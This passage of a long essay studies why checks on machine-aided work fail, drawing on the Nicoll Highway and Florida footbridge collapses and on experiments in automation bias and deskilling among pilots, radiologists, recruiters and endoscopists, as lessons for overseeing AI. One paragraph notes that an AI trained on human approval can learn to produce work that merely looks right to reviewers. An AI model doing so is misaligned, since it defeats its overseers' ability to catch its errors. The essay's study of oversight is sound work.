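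Other measurements from the same place contradicted the adjusted model. Endicott points out that the wall bent more sharply than the model predicted, sharply enough to show that the concrete had yielded and formed a hinge. The adjustment also increased the predicted strut forces, because weaker clay pushes harder on the wall, but the measured forces were falling.

The engineers could have seen the problem without a model. A sound strut behaves like a very stiff spring, so the force in it should rise in proportion as the walls on either side move closer together. At the seventh level, the walls kept moving closer during April while the force in the strut fell, which meant that something in the support system was giving way.

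Matching a single number is poor evidence that a model is right, because different faults can produce the same number. Weak clay behind sound struts could give the same maximum movement as stronger clay behind failing struts, and engineers could distinguish the two only by checking the other readings. After each adjustment, the model matched the instruments again, at least on the number the engineers had chosen. Davies said that the engineers had only "tweaked" parameters and had lacked a satisfactory model from the beginning. The Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*, an interim report from September 2004, criticised the use of back analysis in place of a proper engineering review.

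Large movements had also become familiar. At Davies's talk, Duncan Nicholson of the engineering firm Arup said that about 70% of the 31 instruments measuring wall movement along the excavation had recorded more than predicted. According to World Construction Network, the ground below the excavation had moved 200 to 400 millimetres in other parts of the contract, which were completed without a collapse, so the team had some reason to stay calm. But when most predictions are too low, the most likely explanation is a faulty prediction method, which is what the professor had told them.

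### An alarm for the wrong danger

On the morning of the Nicoll Highway collapse, staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level, and a crew began strengthening them with concrete. The site engineer checked the computerised monitoring and was reassured to see that the strut forces were below their alarm levels. The engineers had set those alarms to warn of too much force in a strut, but the forces were too low because the struts were no longer holding the walls back properly.

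The design called for workers to jack each strut against the walls until it carried 75% of its maximum design force. Within an hour after they fixed the ninth-level strut in place, its force had dropped to about 15% of the design force. It had not passed 35% by the time of the collapse, and the lowest alarm was set at 50%. If all these percentages refer to the same design force, as Endicott's account suggests, a strut in proper condition would have exceeded the lowest alarm level from its first day, so the absence of an alarm was itself a sign that something was wrong.

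An alarm with a lower limit would have caught this problem, possibly weeks earlier, because struts at the seventh and eighth levels had lost their initial force in the same way one and two months before. Endicott calculates that just before the collapse, the nine levels together supplied 67% of the support the design required.

The alarms also tested only the size of the strut readings, which was the least reliable part of the data. David Hight, the contractor's expert, said that all parties accepted the trends in the readings but not their size. The Committee of Inquiry found that the contractor and the LTA had relied extensively on strut readings that turned out to be wrong, and that the supposed specialists who supplied them lacked basic knowledge and experience.

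The site engineer's reassurance resembles an omission error, but the staff could already see the buckled steel without the monitoring system. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling's summary, the final inquiry report listed many other warning signs, including cracks that let in water and soil, sinking ground and loud noises from the struts, but none of them stopped the work in time. The contractor was also trying to finish two months' work in one to meet a handover date, so trust in the instruments was probably not the only reason the work continued.

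Hight disputed that the design errors had made the collapse inevitable. In his analysis, the forces at the eighth and ninth levels hardly changed after the ninth-level connection first yielded, and the collapse needed a separate trigger. He suggested that the walls and the posts supporting the struts had shifted vertically relative to each other and forced the connection sideways. If so, even well-designed force alarms might have given little notice of the final failure, though they could still have shown that the struts were carrying far too little load.

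### What changed afterwards

The LTA immediately appointed independent checkers for all temporary structures then under way, and Singapore's building authority ordered a check of every use of PLAXIS. New rules took monitoring away from the contractor and required alarm limits for each stage of digging. Designers also had to consider fully what would happen if one level of struts failed.

Endicott doubted that the profession had learned enough. In September 2007, a similar excavation, also 30 metres deep with ten levels of struts, collapsed in another city. Its connections had the same basic lack of stiffness, but the investigators lacked the evidence to establish the cause fully. Because the accident happened outside Singapore, it also provides little evidence about whether Singapore's new rules work.

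In his other example, local rules required a designer to analyse an excavation twice, once as if water could drain from the soil and once as if it could not. The designer added a more advanced analysis that modelled the drainage itself, and its result fell between the other two, which looked like good agreement. Several years later, in a dispute over the project, outside experts found that the advanced analysis should almost have matched the analysis that assumed water could drain. The two differed because the designer had set different conditions at the edges of the models without realising that this mattered. Running three analyses had not helped the designer, who could not explain why the results differed.

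### Four models of one bridge

The Florida footbridge designers' models produced results that differed even more. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), describes a concrete span 53 metres long, with a walking deck, a canopy above, and a single row of diagonal and vertical members between them. If one main joint failed, no other part could take over its load.

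The joint that failed was at the north end, where a diagonal member met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees. A force N along the diagonal has two effects on the joint:

horizontal push = N × cos 32° ≈ 0.85 N

downward push = N × sin 32° ≈ 0.53 N

The horizontal push tends to slide the foot of the diagonal off the end of the deck. The downward push clamps the two surfaces together, and this clamping and the steel bars through the joint resist the sliding.

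FIGG, the firm that designed the bridge, built four computer models. Two detailed three-dimensional models gave a horizontal push at this joint of less than 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). A simpler two-dimensional model of the completed bridge gave about 2,000. FIGG used only the three-dimensional models to size all the joints. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a model with a different software package, and their results for the bridge as it stood on the day it collapsed ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips.

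One of FIGG's three-dimensional models was also meant to represent the completed bridge, so the firm had two estimates of much the same force, one twice the other. Although a designer might well prefer the more detailed model, a gap this large means that at least one model is badly wrong, and the cautious course is to design for the higher force until somebody has explained the gap. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG had disregarded the higher figures.

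FIGG also overestimated the strength of the joint. Bridge designers multiply the expected weight by 1.25 when they calculate the load on a part, to build in a safety margin. FIGG applied the same factor to the weight that clamped the joint together, where it reduces the margin by making the joint look stronger than it is. The plans provided 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, and the federal engineers calculated that it needed about 13 square inches more. As with the Sleipner wall, the designers had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength.

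### A reviewer with different software

Florida's transportation department required an independent review of unusual bridges, using "different programs and independent processes" from the designer's. FIGG, the footbridge's designer, had planned to have another of its offices do the review and had not included an outside review in its price. When the department insisted on a separate firm, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering company Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the work for $61,000 and in seven weeks instead of ten, with no change to the written scope of work.

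Louis Berger's engineer used ADINA, a finite element program that FIGG had not used, and so met the requirement for different software. He modelled the finished bridge as one structure and calculated the forces in its members, but he did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it had not been agreed. Louis Berger still certified that it had verified the plans and that they met all requirements.

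A second program protects against faults in the first, such as a software bug or a poor approximation. It could also have shown that FIGG's forces were too low if the reviewer had carried his results through to the joints. But the mistakes that brought down the bridge were in FIGG's choice among its own results and in its calculation of the joint's strength. The reviewer could have calculated every member perfectly in ADINA without testing either of these. He used a different program, but he did not independently check whether the joint could withstand the push.

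Leaving out the joints probably did more harm than leaving out the construction stages. FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave the highest force of all at the joint that failed, so a sound model of the finished bridge alone should have revealed the problem. The reviewer's model already included the force in the diagonal. Multiplying that force by 0.85 would have given the horizontal push, although comparing the push with the joint's strength would have taken more work.

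The state had also rejected the firm's application to do this type of work in 2013 because its engineers lacked the required experience, but the state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further. The state's manual also did not specifically require reviewers to check every joint, and the NTSB thought such a rule might have prevented the collapse.

One reviewer at the transportation department came close to identifying the problem, commenting on the plans that FIGG should pay particular attention to the sliding force at the joints through all phases of the work. FIGG answered that it would verify the stresses at each step in its final design. Anyone who later wondered whether it had done so could point to Louis Berger's certificate, which covered the whole design even though Louis Berger had reviewed only part of it.

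### Cracks in the joint

The bridge showed warning signs before it collapsed, as the Hartford roof had. On 24 February 2018, when the span first carried its own weight, workers heard a loud crack and found damage at the north joint. The cracks grew rapidly after a crew moved the span into place over the road on 10 March. They reached more than 40 times the 0.4-millimetre width that engineers often consider acceptable in reinforced concrete.

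FIGG judged that the cracks were not a safety problem and decided to retighten steel rods inside the diagonal, which it said would return the bridge to an earlier condition. Because of the diagonal's angle, tightening the rods pushed the joint outward with about 1.6 times the force that clamped it down. The firm inspecting the construction asked for a review of the repairs before the work began. But FIGG did not regard the retightening as a change to the design, so nobody outside FIGG reviewed it. The bridge fell on 15 March, just after workers retightened the rods, while traffic was still running underneath.

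In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said he thought each organisation had reasoned that the bridge was safe if FIGG's responsible engineer considered it safe. This is more convincing than his other explanation, complacency, which does not fit the last few days well. People photographed the cracks, exchanged emails about them and held a meeting on the morning of the collapse. They were paying attention but relying on the judgment of the person whose design was in question.

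### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bad checking was only one of several causes in each case. Endicott lists four major causes at Nicoll Highway and 15 contributory ones, including difficult ground, an electricity cable that interrupted the walls, and the hurry to finish. In Florida, the reviewer's fee, the firm's lack of qualifications and the gap in the state's manual were all reasons to expect a weak review. These accounts can show how a check failed, but not how much safer a better check would have made the project.

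After a collapse, investigators search the records for warnings and usually find some, but nobody searches as hard through the records of bridges that are still standing. At Nicoll Highway, most of the instruments whose readings exceeded predictions were in places that never collapsed. Nobody counts the design errors that peer reviewers catch either, so four disasters cannot show how often engineers wrongly trust a computer. The disasters also do not show that using computers made these engineers worse at their jobs over time, because no one measured their judgment before and after.

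AI systems could be harder to oversee than simulation programs because developers often train AI systems on human approval. A system trained this way can learn to produce work that looks right to its reviewers, so that its remaining errors are the ones they tend to miss. PLAXIS, by contrast, would have overestimated the strength of the clay by the same amount whether or not anybody approved the design.

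Other differences favour AI. Louis Berger's engineer knew the joints should be analysed but left them out for lack of time and money. An AI system that could do the analysis quickly and cheaply might have removed that excuse, but only if someone had asked it about the joints and followed up on a result that disagreed with FIGG's.

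## How do people review work that a machine has already checked?

Experiments can measure how often people wrongly trust a machine, which the four collapses could not show. Experimenters know the right answer to every case, decide which ones the machine gets wrong, and can compare people who have its help with people who work alone. Psychologists did this with simulated flying in the 1990s, and later researchers used much the same method with radiologists and recruiters.

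### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Each of 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight runs of about eight minutes each.

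Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the students without it. Commission errors were even more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

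Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they scored 83.0 and the unaided students 71.9. They therefore gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true only of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the result as a cause for alarm about cockpit design.

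The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. A belief that the aid was infallible therefore does not explain these errors. But students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Where the attention goes

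People doing several tasks at once have to neglect something, and an obvious choice is a task that a machine usually handles well. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They report that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that automation bias occurs in teams as well as in individuals.

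Skitka's next experiment supports the point about teams. Some of its 144 students worked alone and others worked in pairs, and the pairs did no better. The second student in each pair had to help watch the display while also solving multiplication problems. Displaying the word "verify" beside every instruction did not help either. Across all conditions, there were on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

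In the first experiment, the aided students watched the gauges less closely, but nothing in the results suggests that they used the spare attention elsewhere, which is harder to explain. If they had moved it to the joystick, they should have followed the target more accurately than the other group. They did not, and they found the work just as difficult.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

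Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little training. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied people who read breast X-rays for a living. They used a program that predates the current generation of AI and marks areas of an X-ray that might show cancer. It found most cancers but put about two marks on the average case, so most of its marks were false alarms.

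The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many that the program had got wrong. It had put no marks on nine of the cancers and had marked only the wrong places on another eleven. Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's marks and decided which women to recall for further tests. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, so few that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. The researchers then showed the same X-rays without any marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

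| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for the unmarked cancers. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

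The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results and could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with the program recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even where the program had marked the cancer correctly and should have helped, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain part of the gap for unmarked cancers but probably not all of it, since that gap was 25 percentage points, compared with 9 for correctly marked cancers.

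Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have looked less carefully at an X-ray with no marks on it. Or they may have seen something suspicious and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless, although the program was not designed to make that judgment. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and both may be correct.

These readers also had reason to find a missing mark reassuring. All 20 had used the program in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. Cancers therefore made up between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases. In the new set they made up 33%, and nobody told the readers that this had changed. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than before because fewer were distracting, although the program had missed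 two thirds of the cancers.

In the earlier trial, fifty readers each judged 180 cases with and without the program, and its marks had no significant effect on how many cancers or how many healthy women they recalled. Looking at individual decisions, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers had changed their minds between the two readings about 28% of the time. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy case without the program tended to judge it better with it. Some of this could be chance, because experts often judge the same case differently the second time. But the team's later summary, *Multidisciplinary study of CAD use in mammography*, points out that a program can help on some cases and do harm on others even when its average effect is close to zero.

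### Does experience protect people?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists thought the suggestions were from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

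*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how accurately readers with different levels of experience graded mammograms when given an AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

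That group had only five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made on their own. Every group gave a wrong grade to about a fifth of the images whose suggested grade was right, so the radiologists did not follow the suggestions blindly.

A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that very experienced readers could resist wrong advice from AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked harmless features, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced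 readers stayed at 19.

The two studies may have had different results partly because the AI told people different things. A mark on a scan gives an expert one place to look and recognise a normal variation, while a suggested grade for a whole breast gives the reader nothing specific to check. But both studies had so few highly experienced readers that chance could also explain the difference.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by contrast, cites several imaging studies in which AI support improved diagnosis and made readers agree more often. Experiments on automation bias deliberately include many wrong suggestions, so they measure how people respond to errors, not how often errors occur in practice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of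 the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject useful advice because it comes from a machine.

AI can affect reviewers' judgment even when it gives no opinion on the case they are reviewing. Some clinics might use it to sort examinations by risk, which would give certain radiologists far more cancer cases than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that these radiologists would unconsciously change how much suspicion they need before recalling a patient. The same concern would apply to people who see only the cases that an AI monitor has flagged.

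Language models may add another problem because they give advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that this makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. The mammography results are a poor substitute for such a test because a language model usually gives reasons. Those reasons could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, but they could also let a doctor see where the argument fails.

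### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Unlike the experiments above, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the quality of the aid to see how this affected people's effort. In the study, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so their scores showed whether each decision was right.

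The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three versions of it, which were right in about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of cases. They knew what accuracy to expect and had eight practice cases with feedback to get used to the AI. They earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table's estimates cover the 32 cases that followed and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
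|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent about 11 seconds less on each application than recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate. Dell'Acqua interprets this as people "falling asleep at the wheel" when the AI is good. But recruiters with the better AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, and the small difference could easily be chance. It would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder than usual. The groups opened nearly the same number of sections in each application.

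The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 74.4% and 75.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. The group with the weaker AI scored higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Most of that group's advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

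Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85% AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. They overrode it often enough to end up about 11 percentage points less accurate than that. The instructions also described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. For example, the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins notes that this wording could have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

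If "followed" means the recruiters made the same yes-or-no decision as the AI, the table also gives a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors they caught. Each override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With the 85% AI, recruiters overrode about 26 recommendations in every 100 and made about 11 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. They must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 right answers. With the 75% AI, they overrode 47 in every 100 and made about as many correct decisions as the AI alone, so they must have corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overturned about 23 right answers.

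The estimate for the weaker AI should not carry much weight as evidence that a weaker AI keeps people alert, even though it looks strong. If following the AI means simply agreeing with it, then recruiters who misjudged 28% of applicants on their own caught nearly every error the AI made, which is hard to believe. The measure of following may therefore mean something other than simple agreement.

The clearest failure in the experiment was too little reliance on the AI. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15% of cases and were almost always wrong when they did.

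### Why a rarely wrong aid is hard to check

A good aid makes few errors, so reviewers have little reason to keep looking for them and little chance to learn what they look like. Even reviewers who stay attentive face a problem, because the better the aid is, the more likely they are to be wrong when they disagree with it.

Suppose that a reviewer and an aid each give a yes-or-no answer and that their mistakes are independent. If the reviewer is right with probability r and the aid with probability a, then when they disagree, the chance that the reviewer is right is

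r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will disagree with an aid that is right 80% of the time on 260 cases in 1,000. She will be right in 180 of those, or 69%, so it makes sense for her to trust her own judgment. If the aid is right 99% of the time, they will disagree on 108 cases, and she will be right in only 9, or 8%.

Her skill is the same in both situations. But when she disagrees with the better aid, she would usually be right to assume that she has misread the case. If she acted on that assumption, she would let 9 of the aid's 10 errors through after noticing them. To catch those 9, she would have to settle 108 disagreements some other way, such as with a test or a colleague's opinion. People in a busy clinic or office may not think that worthwhile.

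A reviewer with unusual knowledge of a case should give her own view more weight than this average suggests. For example, a radiologist who remembers that the program often misses a certain kind of tumour has good reason to ignore the absence of a mark when she suspects one. Reviewers can only do this if they know where the aid tends to fail, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

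### When it makes sense to check less

Dell'Acqua's paper includes a mathematical model of a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort and find the right one. The reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision and loses C by making the effort. The reviewer should make the effort only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.10 and the AI is wrong in 15% of cases. If the reviewer cannot tell which cases are wrong, she should check everything. All her decisions will be correct, and after subtracting the effort she is left with 0.90 per case. If a better AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, she should accept its answers. Only 95% of her decisions will be correct, but she is left with 0.95 per case. The better AI leaves her better off but makes her decisions less accurate, even though she acts sensibly in both cases.

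To keep the model's mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always leads to the right answer. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI. When checking is this unreliable, the case for accepting a good recommendation is even stronger.

The flight experiment gives a rough idea of when an aid does more harm than good. The aid gained the students 11.2 correct responses and lost them 6.2, so it was worth having unless the errors it led to were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. If the students had treated a less reliable aid the same way, it would have caused more errors than it prevented once it failed on more than about one event in five. In some jobs, errors differ this much in seriousness. A radiologist who misses a cancer usually does far more harm than one who recalls a healthy woman for another test, although there are many more healthy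 women to recall by mistake.

Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of a warning can be rational, but only if the aid keeps performing as it did before. The readers in their study had formed their habits on cases where the program missed about a third of the cancers, and then saw a set where it missed two thirds. A similar change could happen in a hospital that updated its software or began to treat different patients, and readers who had stopped checking unmarked X-rays would have little chance of noticing.

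The reviewer in Dell'Acqua's model also bears all the consequences of her mistakes, which is rare in real work. A recruiter stood to lose part of a $20 bonus for choosing badly, whereas a company could spend years with the wrong employee. In screening, a reader who checks less saves effort, but the patient suffers if a cancer is missed. Checking less can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when the people who depend on the review would want more checking.

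## Do people lose skill after working with AI?

The experiments on flying, mammography and hiring measured mistakes that people made while a machine was helping them. These mistakes do not show that people lost skill, because a radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the program did not mark might easily find it when working without the program. Researchers can detect deskilling only by testing people without the aid, and few have done this with AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, from four Polish clinics.

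### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, these programs raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

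Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after such a program was introduced. The four clinics installed it in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after installation. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the program. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

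The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but they suggest that most of the adenomas the doctors no longer found were less serious.

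### What else changed that winter

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. The clinics also differed a great deal. The post-installation detection rates in this table are calculated from the study's counts for each clinic.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, without its help |
|---|---|---|
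| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Most of the fall came from the two clinics that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why rates fell furthest at these two clinics, but it would explain the overall fall only if the autumn had been unusually good for the four clinics together.

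The workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors who hurry are likely to find less, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, which limits how well they could adjust for changes in the mix of patients.

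Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, more than in those without it during the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before AI arrived. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the study to indicate that AI still spots more cancers overall. But if the program helped as much as it had in the trials, the rate should have been well above 28.4%. Either the doctors' own searching had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload reduced detection both with and without AI, which would require no loss of skill.

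Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was installed, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less thoroughly without them, and a reminder might be enough to correct this.

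In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to other parts, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. The argument also has a limit for anyone who oversees an AI, because an overseer must keep the ability to find what the AI misses.

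Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. They called for clinical trials to determine whether the effect was real.

### The Norwegian and Japanese follow-ups

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

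| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group got significantly better or worse after losing the AI. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate appeared to rise by about 4 points, mostly because three doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. When the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03).

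For the experienced doctors, the odds after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. However, the Norwegian count left out growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a similar decline if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped finding small adenomas.

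Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit lost attention better than lost skill, but nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the months they used it, so they may never have had a loss to recover from. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm.

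Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years as they worked both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement could have come from three years of experience.

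Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, were concerned that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that the AI's marks may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the gap probably reflected differences between the patients. This is plausible, since growths that size are hard to overlook. But if the patients differed in ways the researchers had not measured, the favourable results about adenomas are less certain too.

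### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The researchers first tested hand-flying by gradually taking away the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two of the pilots ever practised flying without both. Even so, during arrival and approach, the pilots were not significantly worse at keeping to their course, height and speed by hand than with the automation. With so few pilots, Casner and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference, and they describe the pilots as somewhat rusty.

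The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers switched off the computer that normally follows the route and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot made no such error. The others lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

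The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed them until the aircraft warned of a stall.

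Reviewing an AI's work is more like navigating and diagnosing failures than holding a course, so these results are concerning. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Some of the errors, especially those on the instrument failures, may only reflect how difficult the tasks were.

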